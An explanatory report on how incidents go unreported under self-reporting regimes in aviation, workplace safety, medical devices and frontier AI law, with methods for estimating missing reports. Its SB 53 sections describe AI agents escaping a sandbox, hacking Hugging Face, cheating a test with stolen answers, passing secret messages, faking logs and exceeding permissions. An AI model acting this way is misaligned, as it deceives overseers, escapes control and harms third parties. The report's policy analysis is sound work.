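# Underreporting in self-reported incident regimes and how to detect it

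## How incident self-reporting works and where reports are lost

In a self-reported incident regime, the organisation or person involved in an incident is responsible for reporting it. Airlines, factories, hospitals and medical device makers have worked under such regimes for decades, and several governments have now extended the idea to companies that develop advanced AI. Each regime defines which events should be reported, called reportable events, and most set a deadline. If a reportable event occurs and nobody files by the deadline, the report is missing. The regulator will often not know this, because the decision to report is left to the party with the most to lose from it.

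Regulators accept that weakness because the alternatives cost more. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that companies know about failures that government cannot observe. A regulator that collects reports does not have to list every possible harm in advance or inspect continuously, and companies incur costs only when something has gone wrong. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues give a further reason for collecting reports on AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, which is that many risks depend on context and appear only after release, so testing beforehand cannot catch them. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that compliance can be low even where the law requires reports, citing the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

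### Mandatory and voluntary schemes

Some regimes require incident reports by law, while others make them voluntary. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. Voluntary schemes more often collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than severe harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

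The two designs also serve different purposes. Holding companies to account requires names and penalties, but learning from mistakes requires people to speak freely, which the threat of a fine discourages. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both.

Where reports are lost also depends on whether the reporter is a company or an individual. A pilot can file a report herself, but an injury enters a factory's record only if a worker tells a supervisor and the supervisor writes it down. Either of them may stay silent, and their motives differ.

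Five regimes supply most of the evidence on missing reports:

- NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and confidential. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for it, and pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all report to it. NASA has received over two million reports since 1975.
- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their medical devices. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers under a legal duty file 90% of the reports in the agency's central database.
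- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires US employers to keep a log of work injuries. They must also report a death within eight hours and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an in-patient hospital stay within 24, as Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, note.
- Breach notification laws in US states require companies that lose control of personal data to tell the people affected and, in many states, the attorney general.
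- The frontier AI laws are the newest. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same category from 2027, and the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

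### The steps from event to report

An event becomes a usable report only after several steps. A person or instrument must detect it. Someone must then recognise it as the kind of event the regime covers, record it, judge it reportable, and file the report on time. Finally, someone must code the report correctly, or people searching the database will not find it.

*Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) describes the steps between an American workplace injury and the national statistics as a series of filters. It adapts a model that Webb and colleagues had built in Australia. A strained back enters the statistics only if the worker notices the injury, connects it with the job, thinks it worth reporting and tells a supervisor. The supervisor must believe the worker. The injury must then lead to a day off, restricted work or medical treatment, and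 the supervisor must enter it in the log. Finally, the Bureau of Labor Statistics must select that log for its annual survey. Statisticians can correct for this last step because it is ordinary sampling, but they need outside information to correct for the earlier ones.

Reports are lost in different ways at each step. For detection, Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This figure may overstate how well the monitors work, because it excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

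People can know about an event without recognising it as a reportable incident. Milton and colleagues, whose work Azaroff and colleagues summarise, examined the medical charts of 67 asthma patients in Massachusetts and found 14 cases that came from work. The asthma was known in all 14 cases, but doctors had asked only two of the patients about their jobs and had noted work-related symptoms in none of them.

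Some underreporting is more deliberate. Managers at a factory that made baseball caps reduced their injury count by recording new injuries in the same report as old ones. Companies that fear litigation may write less down, which Wei and Heim list among the legal problems that weaken reporting duties. Later audits of the files will miss events that were never recorded.

A company has more room to underreport when it judges whether an event is reportable. In 1997 OSHA cited a plastics plant whose human resources manager had logged only injuries that required hospitalisation, cost more than $200 or took three doctor's appointments. Companies sometimes use exemptions in the law to avoid reporting. Kesari, whose research Wei and Heim describe, studied state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data, and found that companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption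 key.

Deadlines also cause some reports to be lost, because a company that is still investigating may prefer to wait until it understands what happened. To address this, Wei and Heim suggest requiring a short notice soon after discovery and the details later.

Coding errors can hide incidents that were recorded. Sorock and colleagues interviewed 134 former hospital patients in New Jersey who had work-related finger or thumb amputations. The discharge database did not list 25 of them under workers' compensation. Thirteen of those were self-employed and so not eligible. The other 12, or 9% of the 134, were apparently miscoded, and a researcher who searched by payment type would have missed them.

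These losses compound. Let p₁ to p₆ be the share of events that pass each step, counting only events that passed the steps before it. The share that passes all six is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆. If every step passes 90%, the total is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, even though no single step would look very faulty on inspection. Perfecting one step raises the total only to 59%. Improving one step helps more when it is much worse than the rest. If five steps pass 95% and one passes 30%, the total is 23%, and doubling the weak step's pass rate doubles the total.

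Events also differ in how likely they are to pass each step. Suppose that half of all events are severe and pass each step 99% of the time, while the other half are minor and pass 81% of the time. The average at the first step is still 90%, but about 61% of events get through all six steps, and severe events make up 77% of the reports. Webb and colleagues predicted this pattern for injuries, expecting them to become "fewer and more severe" at successive levels. An analyst who treats filed reports as a fair sample will therefore underestimate the number of events and overestimate how serious the typical event is.

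Incidents pass through a similar chain before they reach public AI incident databases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe six filters in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up that report, and the event has to fit the database's scope. They write that the biases at these stages "compound multiplicatively". A database will probably include a chatbot's shocking output that spreads on social media but miss a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country, because no single victim has the means to pursue it.

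Mengesha and colleagues rank types of incident by how likely they are to get through, but they did not measure the pass rates, so the chain cannot yet be used to estimate how many incidents are missing. The chain also differs from a legal regime because the databases draw mainly on news articles, so journalists and editors fill the role that a company's compliance staff would otherwise have. The results depend heavily on editorial method. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The difference is partly because the OECD's software can split one story into several entries when articles appear more than four days apart, so a database can count some incidents twice even if it misses most of them.

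### The reporting fraction

The reporting fraction is the number of reports filed divided by the number of reportable events that occurred. If 200 reportable events happened and companies filed 50 reports, the fraction is 25% and 150 reports are missing. Duplicates and reports of events that never met the definition inflate the report count and need to be removed. The number of reportable events is harder to determine because nobody has a complete list of them.

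Without that number a rising count is ambiguous. The count is the product of three things:

reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × reporting fraction

Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as flights, hours worked or runs of an AI agent. Reports might rise from 100 to 150 because exposure grew by 50%, because the number of incidents per unit of exposure grew by 50%, or because the share of incidents reported rose from 40% to 60%. The third would be an improvement, but a regulator that mistakes it for a decline in safety and punishes the companies that filed more reports gives them a reason to file fewer.

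Incident reports can grow much faster than the harm they are meant to track. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of such conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations in which users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the estimated rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published rates to every company's chatbot. The interpretation that use had grown while each conversation had become safer received only 58.6% of the model's weight.

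Trends in reported incidents are more trustworthy than levels if the share of incidents that get reported is stable, because the bias then cancels when you compare one year with the next. But that share tends to change when reporting is under scrutiny, for instance after a scandal or a new law, which is when people will want to know the trend.

### Motives for silence and for reporting

Liability is the reason most often cited for companies not reporting. Wei and Heim find that individuals and companies commonly name legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their top reasons for not reporting. In cyber insurance, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. Concern for reputation also discourages reporting. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that an organisation that discloses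 an AI incident gets the bad publicity, while the benefit goes to everyone who learns from it. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) calls this a collective action problem, since a developer has little reason to go first if it cannot trust competitors to follow. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that fear of exposing intellectual property also makes companies reluctant to report.

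Companies and their managers can also benefit financially from low counts. Azaroff and colleagues recount a 1987 finding by the National Academy of Sciences that several of the largest US corporations had wilfully underreported injuries. The companies wanted to avoid OSHA inspections, and their plants competed to show low injury rates, which improved supervisors' performance reviews. Some managers' bonuses and promotions also depended on these rates. OSHA at times made this worse by aiming its enforcement at employers with high recorded rates, so recording injuries honestly could lead to an inspection.

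Kyung and colleagues reviewed 20 US studies, 12 of which examined why individual workers did not report injuries. All 12 found that fear was a reason, mostly fear of losing a job or a promotion, or of being known as careless or a complainer. Ten found that reporting took too much time and effort, and nine found that workers did not know how to report or that they should. Workers also said that their injuries were minor, but there is some reason to doubt this. In a survey of hospital cleaners in Baltimore cited by Azaroff and colleagues, this was one of the most common explanations, yet in 64% of the responses about unreported injuries, workers said that the injury had needed medical care.

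The best-known inducement to report is immunity. NASA removes identifying details from ASRS reports, and the FAA, with some exceptions, may not use them for enforcement. According to slides from NASA (2021), a pilot who has broken a rule can avoid the penalty by reporting within ten days, if the FAA has not found that pilot in violation in the previous five years. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, guidance from an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that pilots often file for this reason. ASRS therefore probably receives more reports of events in which a pilot fears punishment than of equally dangerous events in which nobody broke a rule.

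Offering immunity does not always persuade companies to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the ASRS model, again with NASA as the neutral recipient, but only 23 of some 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because developers have been reluctant to share technical information.

A legal duty to report helps, but it does not eliminate underreporting. *The Effect of Message Type on Physician Compliance with Disease Reporting Requirements* (Brissette, Gelberg and Grey, 2006) describes underreporting of disease as widespread despite mandatory reporting laws. Whether a company reports depends largely on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Suppose that reporting an incident costs the company C in lawsuits and lost business, that hiding it adds a penalty F if the truth comes out, and that the chance of exposure is q. Silence then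 costs q × (C + F) on average, which is cheaper than reporting when q is below C / (C + F). If F is one tenth of C, a company that cares only about money will stay silent unless the chance of exposure is at least about 91%. If F is ten times C, that threshold falls to about 9%. Larger penalties therefore encourage reporting, and so does a higher q, which requires a record of the event that the company does not control.

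## Deciding which reports are missing and which were never required

An incident may have no report on file because the law did not cover it or because the report was late, rather than because a required report was never filed. An analyst has to sort unreported incidents by cause before estimating how many reports are missing, because each cause has its own remedy.

| What happened | Is a report missing? | What would help |
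|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the company detected the event | Yes, though the company may have broken no rule | Better monitoring, or instruments that record events automatically |
| People knew about the event but did not recognise it as reportable | Yes | Clearer definitions, worked examples, training |
| The event fell outside the definition | No | A change to the definition |
| The company filed after the deadline | Yes at the deadline, though the report arrives later | A short first notice, and checks on dates |
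| The company knew it had to report and did not | Yes | Independent records of events, audits, protection for whistleblowers, penalties |

Sorting can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose that news stories and court records reveal 100 incidents in an industry, and that companies reported 40 of them on time. Before sorting, the reporting fraction is 40%. But 25 of the other 60 fall outside the definition, so only 75 were reportable and the fraction is 53%. Companies reported another ten late, which raises the fraction to 67% and leaves 25 incidents with no report at all. If companies never detected ten of these and failed to recognise nine as reportable, they knowingly withheld six of the 60 incidents that first looked like violations.

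Undetected events are hard to classify because many reporting deadlines start when the company discovers the event. If nobody notices it, the report never falls due, so a company with poor monitoring owes fewer reports. An analyst should still count these events as missing, but separately from other missing reports, since penalties for not reporting will not make companies report events they did not see.

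It is also hard to tell an honest mistake from concealment, because both leave the regulator with no report and differ in what people at the company believed. The manager at the plastics plant who logged only injuries above his own cost threshold might have misunderstood the rule or been evading it. Usually only internal records or a witness can settle that, so outsiders who estimate underreporting should not describe every missing report as a cover-up.

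### How a definition moves the count

Under OSHA's rule for recording injuries, small differences in treatment can decide whether an employer must record an injury. Treatment makes an injury recordable only if it goes beyond first aid, and OSHA lists the treatments that count as first aid. Closing a cut with adhesive strips is first aid, but stitches are medical treatment. Ibuprofen is first aid at over-the-counter strength and medical treatment at prescription strength.

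At a hypothetical meat plant, 200 workers cut their hands in a year and none of them misses work. Doctors stitch 80 of the cuts, which makes those 80 recordable, and the plant logs 60 of them, so its reporting fraction is 75%. If OSHA reclassified adhesive strips as medical treatment, and nurses had used them on 50 of the other cuts, the plant would have 130 recordable injuries and the same 60 entries would give a fraction of 46%. The new definition alone would make compliance appear to collapse. An analyst comparing years before and after such a change has to apply the same definition to both.

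Employers can also influence whether an injury must be recorded. A manager who sends workers to a clinic that prefers to close cuts with adhesive strips rather than stitches will have a shorter log without hiding anything. An audit of the log would find nothing wrong, because those injuries were never recordable.

The major advantage of OSHA's line between first aid and medical treatment is that it depends on what a clinic records. An inspector can check the clinic's file against the employer's log to see whether a stitched cut was left out.

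### What frontier developers must report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
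- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of SB 53's four incident categories require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. If a thief copied a company's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under SB 53. The deception category requires no harm, but it covers only deception outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A developer that tests whether its model will deceive it therefore does not have to report that the model did.

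The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, usually gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority could be a police force instead of Cal OES. The report can be very short. Cal OES's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more.

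Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES must review developers' reports and may ignore the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so an outsider cannot look up whether a company filed one. From January 2027 Cal OES must publish a yearly summary, but only of anonymised, aggregated information. Cal OES may also designate a federal rule as equivalent to California's, and developers could then choose to comply with that rule instead. The federal rule need not require reports to be sent to California, so after a designation, some reports that seem to be missing from Cal OES's files may have gone to the federal government instead.

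Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena. Other requirements in the two laws are stronger than California's, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes, but an event outside California's definition is also outside theirs. Comparing the three states' report counts therefore would not reveal the events that the shared definition leaves out.

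In the European Union, a security breach can be reportable even when nobody has been injured, which is rarely so in California. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, spells out how. The code's deadlines, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and the public does not see them.

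The European code has gaps too. In one incident, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI treated this as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, rather than as a security incident. The Next Web concludes that the incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

### Did the Hugging Face intrusion meet the threshold?

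In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). A Cal OES spokesperson said more generally that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

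Nobody was physically hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined each of that category's conditions and found them all uncertain.

One condition is that the model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions. Later that summer METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local recounts. Snow had given his view about two weeks earlier. The faked logs make it considerably easier to argue that the agents deceived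 OpenAI.

The law also excludes certain safety evaluations, though probably not OpenAI's. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running, but the wording that Arnold and Llerena quote covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack inside a controlled environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.

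The hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it does, since an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. They add that most improvements in AI capability raise the potential consequences of what agents do, so greater hacking skill alone cannot meet the condition. One reply is that the small amount of damage should not be decisive, because deception is the only one of the four categories that does not require harm. But somebody would still have to show that the intrusion made a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion materially more likely, and experts will disagree about that forecast.

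Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though less obvious than it sounded, and no court has tested it. An estimate of missing reports should list the intrusion as disputed and give results with and without it. If the state is right, OpenAI owed no report, so none is missing. If the state is wrong, it is less clear when the report was due. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards. Under SB 53, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, which could mean the day it sees something odd or the day it understands what happened, possibly weeks later.

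Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If almost nothing qualifies, we would expect Cal OES to have no reports whether the industry complied perfectly or ignored the law, so a count of reports is little evidence of compliance.

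The definition of a reportable incident could determine whether a large number of events count. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Perhaps none of them was reportable on Cal OES's reading of SB 53, but all of them might be if losing control of a model were enough on its own, so the denominator of OpenAI's reporting fraction could be anywhere from zero to more than 80.

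### Proposals to widen the definition

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed an earlier California safety bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI defines these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

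In the passage that Engadget quotes, the request is for monitoring, which would help with incidents that nobody detects. It would help with unreported ones only if the amended law also required developers to report what they found. The definition is also narrow, covering only events that both breach someone else's security controls and threaten someone else's confidential information. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI nevertheless welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI. The proposal came in the last days of the legislative session, and the 15-day rule was still in place in mid-November.

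That month California's government published its own plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It would extend the reporting duty to losses of control such as the Hugging Face intrusion, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes. It would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). These changes are not yet binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting".

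*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, reaches a similar but more general conclusion. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents, and they list how to triage that information among the choices that will shape the regime for years. They reason that if policymakers act too early they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait they leave people exposed, so a law like SB 53 should generate evidence in the meantime. That reasoning favours a wider definition, since a duty to report only after people have died produces evidence too late to prevent those deaths.

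Arnold and Llerena would go further than either OpenAI or the state. They would require companies to report any event that would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. This would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception could also trigger a report, but neither would be a condition for one, because a company often cannot tell whether its model deceived it until somebody has investigated.

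The proposals would produce different counts from the same events. The table applies three of their definitions, as worded, to incidents from 2026. The third comes from Bonta's complaint, in which he alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI.

| Incident | SB 53 today | OpenAI's proposal | Any loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Disputed; the state says no | Yes | Yes |
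| Posts on the German wiki | No | Probably not, unless confidential data was at risk | Probably yes |
| Agents compromising OpenAI's own systems | Only if the deception clause applies | No, because no third party was involved | Yes |

### The cost of more reports

Wider definitions produce more reports that someone has to read. If all 80 of OpenAI's losses of control had happened in one year, Cal OES would have received a report from the company every four or five days, which a small team could handle. NASA's aviation scheme, by comparison, has averaged about 40,000 reports a year.

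The reporting load would be much heavier if the definition covered lesser misbehaviour. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks, so a duty to report every attempt could make the serious cases hard to find. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a badly drafted rule could require a separate report for each.

Reporting also burdens companies, most of all in the first days, when the people who would write the report are also trying to contain the incident. Arnold and Llerena disagree with the state's plan here because they think reports of many events, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, can wait longer than reports of an emergency. Where reporting quickly would interfere with the response, they favour a short first notice, as Wei and Heim do. The 48-hour deadline would be reasonable for such a notice, but for a full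 account it would probably produce many reports that were wrong and needed amending.

For minor events, periodic totals would take less work than individual reports, and California could collect them through an existing requirement. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, large developers must send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. If each summary also gave the number of agent runs and the number of times an agent exceeded its permissions, the state could tell whether incidents had risen only because use had. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only what its assessments find, and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be, it can report less by making them less thorough.

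On balance, there is a strong case for requiring reports of loss of control even when no one is injured, because such events are serious and, judging by the numbers OpenAI has admitted to, few enough for the reports to be read. The wording of the trigger matters as much as its breadth. If the trigger is a model's use of deceptive techniques, a company can interpret that in its own favour without lying. It is easier to check whether an agent entered a network without permission, because logs can show it, including those of the company whose network it entered. A rule based on facts like this would give an inspector a record to compare with the reporting company's filings, as the clinic's file does in an injury case.

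## Checking filed reports for lateness and misclassification

The cheapest way for a regulator to check for underreporting is to examine the reports it already holds. Analysts look for late reports, descriptions that contradict the company's chosen category, duplicates, and breaks in a company's usual filing pattern. The best evidence on these checks comes from the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE), the FDA's collection of medical device reports.

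### The FDA's rules and its database

In the United States, a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It has 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days for certain high-risk events, according to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (2026) lists the European Union's deadlines as ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents, so a death report filed on day 20 is on time in the United States but late in the European Union.

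Manufacturers have had this duty since 1984. Hospitals and nursing homes had none until the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, according to *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Doctors and patients may also report voluntarily, but manufacturers file nearly all the reports, so MAUDE mostly reflects what companies learned and chose to send.

MAUDE does not record how many devices are in use, so analysts cannot turn its report counts into rates without outside data. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* used yearly sales figures from the manufacturer to calculate a rate for the gel, which protects the rectum during prostate radiotherapy.

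The FDA is replacing MAUDE, but the new system may not solve this problem. In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to combine seven databases and publish reports in real time. The agency planned to add device reports by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note from that month, still described the device data as coming "in the near future", and the move was unfinished in October. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* (2026) criticises the drug reports already in AEMS for containing duplicates and lacking figures on how many people take each drug.

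### Late reports

To measure lateness, an analyst subtracts the date on which the manufacturer learned of an event from the date on which the FDA received the report. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, did this for every initial report that manufacturers sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. There were 4,432,548 reports from 3,028 manufacturers. The journal's own summary, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), gives these results:

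| Time from learning of the event to filing | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 13.5% of the total, were demonstrably late. BMJ Group's headline figure of over 1.2 million also includes reports with no usable date, which make up more than half of it. If every undated report was late, the share would be 29%, so the true share is somewhere between 13.5% and 29%. Among reports with valid dates, 16% were late. MedTech Dive notes that the researchers want the FDA to make the date compulsory on electronic reports, presumably because a company can avoid this check by leaving the date out.

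Reports of deaths were late less often than others. At least 7% missed the deadline, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. But manufacturers were late more often when reporting on riskier devices. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of device and 6.9% for the lowest.

Lateness was also concentrated in a few companies. Becton Dickinson filed 25.2% of all late reports, Medtronic 19.5% and Dentsply 10.1%. Many late reports arrived in large batches. Schneider describes a glucose monitor that accounted for roughly 42,000 late reports, or 7% of the total. Its manufacturer had filed other reports on it steadily and on time, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device, so a lateness check before the recall would have found nothing wrong.

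A company that searches its old records and files what it finds will look worse on this check than a company that never searches. Becton Dickinson said that its late reports came from a review of two million service records after an inspection in 2020, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). If so, those reports had been missing until the review. Everhart and colleagues suggest regularly publishing a list of the manufacturers with the most late reports, to shame them into reporting on time. Such a list would encourage companies to file new reports on time, but it would also give them a reason not to search for old complaints they had failed to report.

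The researchers could not tell why companies were late. Some may have needed time to verify the events, and others may have knowingly withheld reports. Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its breathing machines before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. The rules forbid late filing whatever the reason, but the reason matters when estimating how many reports are still missing. A company that is slow to verify will eventually file, while one that is hiding something may not.

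Delays can also help an analyst estimate how many reports are still to come. In the study, about 84% of reports with valid dates had arrived by day 30 and 89% by day 180. If an industry has filed 840 reports by day 30 on the events it learned of in a given month, the analyst can expect about 840 / 0.84 = 1,000 in the end. The analyst should group reports by when the company learned of the event, because otherwise recent months will look complete when they are not. The estimate covers only reports that companies will eventually file, and it works badly for a single company, since a few firms with large backlogs account for most of the delay.

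The check relies on the date the manufacturer says it learned of the event. A company that enters a later date will appear to have reported on time, and the FDA would need the original complaint to notice.

### Deaths filed as injuries or malfunctions

The person filing a device report with the FDA classifies the event as a death, injury, malfunction or other event, and describes what happened. If the description contradicts the category, the report may be misclassified. This matters because the FDA routinely reviews every report filed as a death, but not every report in the other categories. Under the rules, the filer should choose death if the device may have caused or contributed to a death, or if nobody knows why the patient died.

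Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, looked for misfiled deaths in MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020. Their method had three steps:

1. Software searched the descriptions for terms such as "patient expired" and found 290,141 reports. Reporters had classified 151,145 of these as deaths, leaving about 139,000 in other categories.
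2. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports from the other categories. In 23% of them, the patient had died.
3. They applied that share to all the reports in the other categories, which gave about 31,552 misfiled deaths.

In the study, misfiled deaths made up 23% of the reports that contained a suspicious term and that the reporter had not filed as a death, but 17% of all deaths (31,552 / (31,552 + 151,145)). An analyst who counts only reports filed as deaths needs to add about 21% to that count (31,552 / 151,145).

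A sample of 1,000 is large enough for 139,000 reports because the margin of error depends mainly on the size of the sample. For a share p in a sample of n, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 2.6 percentage points either way. One person could read that many reports in a few weeks, so most regulators could repeat this check every year.

The result is probably low, because a search for terms about dying misses descriptions that leave out what happened to the patient. Misclassification also varies by device and type of harm, so the 17% figure should not be applied everywhere. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (2026) reviewed 6,930 reports on devices that treat irregular heartbeats. Of the 600 reports of strokes and similar events, 23 (about 4%) were filed as malfunctions.

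Reports can also be filed in too serious a category. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) found only two reports filed as deaths among those it examined, and both described the death as unrelated to the device, a blood glucose monitor. Software that moved every report containing the word "died" into the death category would add errors like these, so somebody has to read at least a sample.

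### Duplicates and summaries

One event can have several rows in MAUDE, because a manufacturer may send follow-ups to its first report, and a hospital and a manufacturer may each report the same failure. Duplicates left in the data can hide missing reports elsewhere. Analysts usually merge rows that share a report number or database key, as researchers did in *National Analysis of Adverse Events Involving Distal Radius Plate Systems*, a study of implants for broken wrists. This catches follow-ups but misses separate reports from different senders, which someone has to find by comparing the descriptions. In *Adverse events associated with full-thickness resection devices in gastrointestinal endoscopy* (2026), two researchers picked out suspected duplicates and a third verified them without seeing the others' judgements.

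Merging by number can also delete real events. Some companies appear to have used the same report number for more than one event, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* (2019). An analyst should read a sample of the merged rows before trusting the new total.

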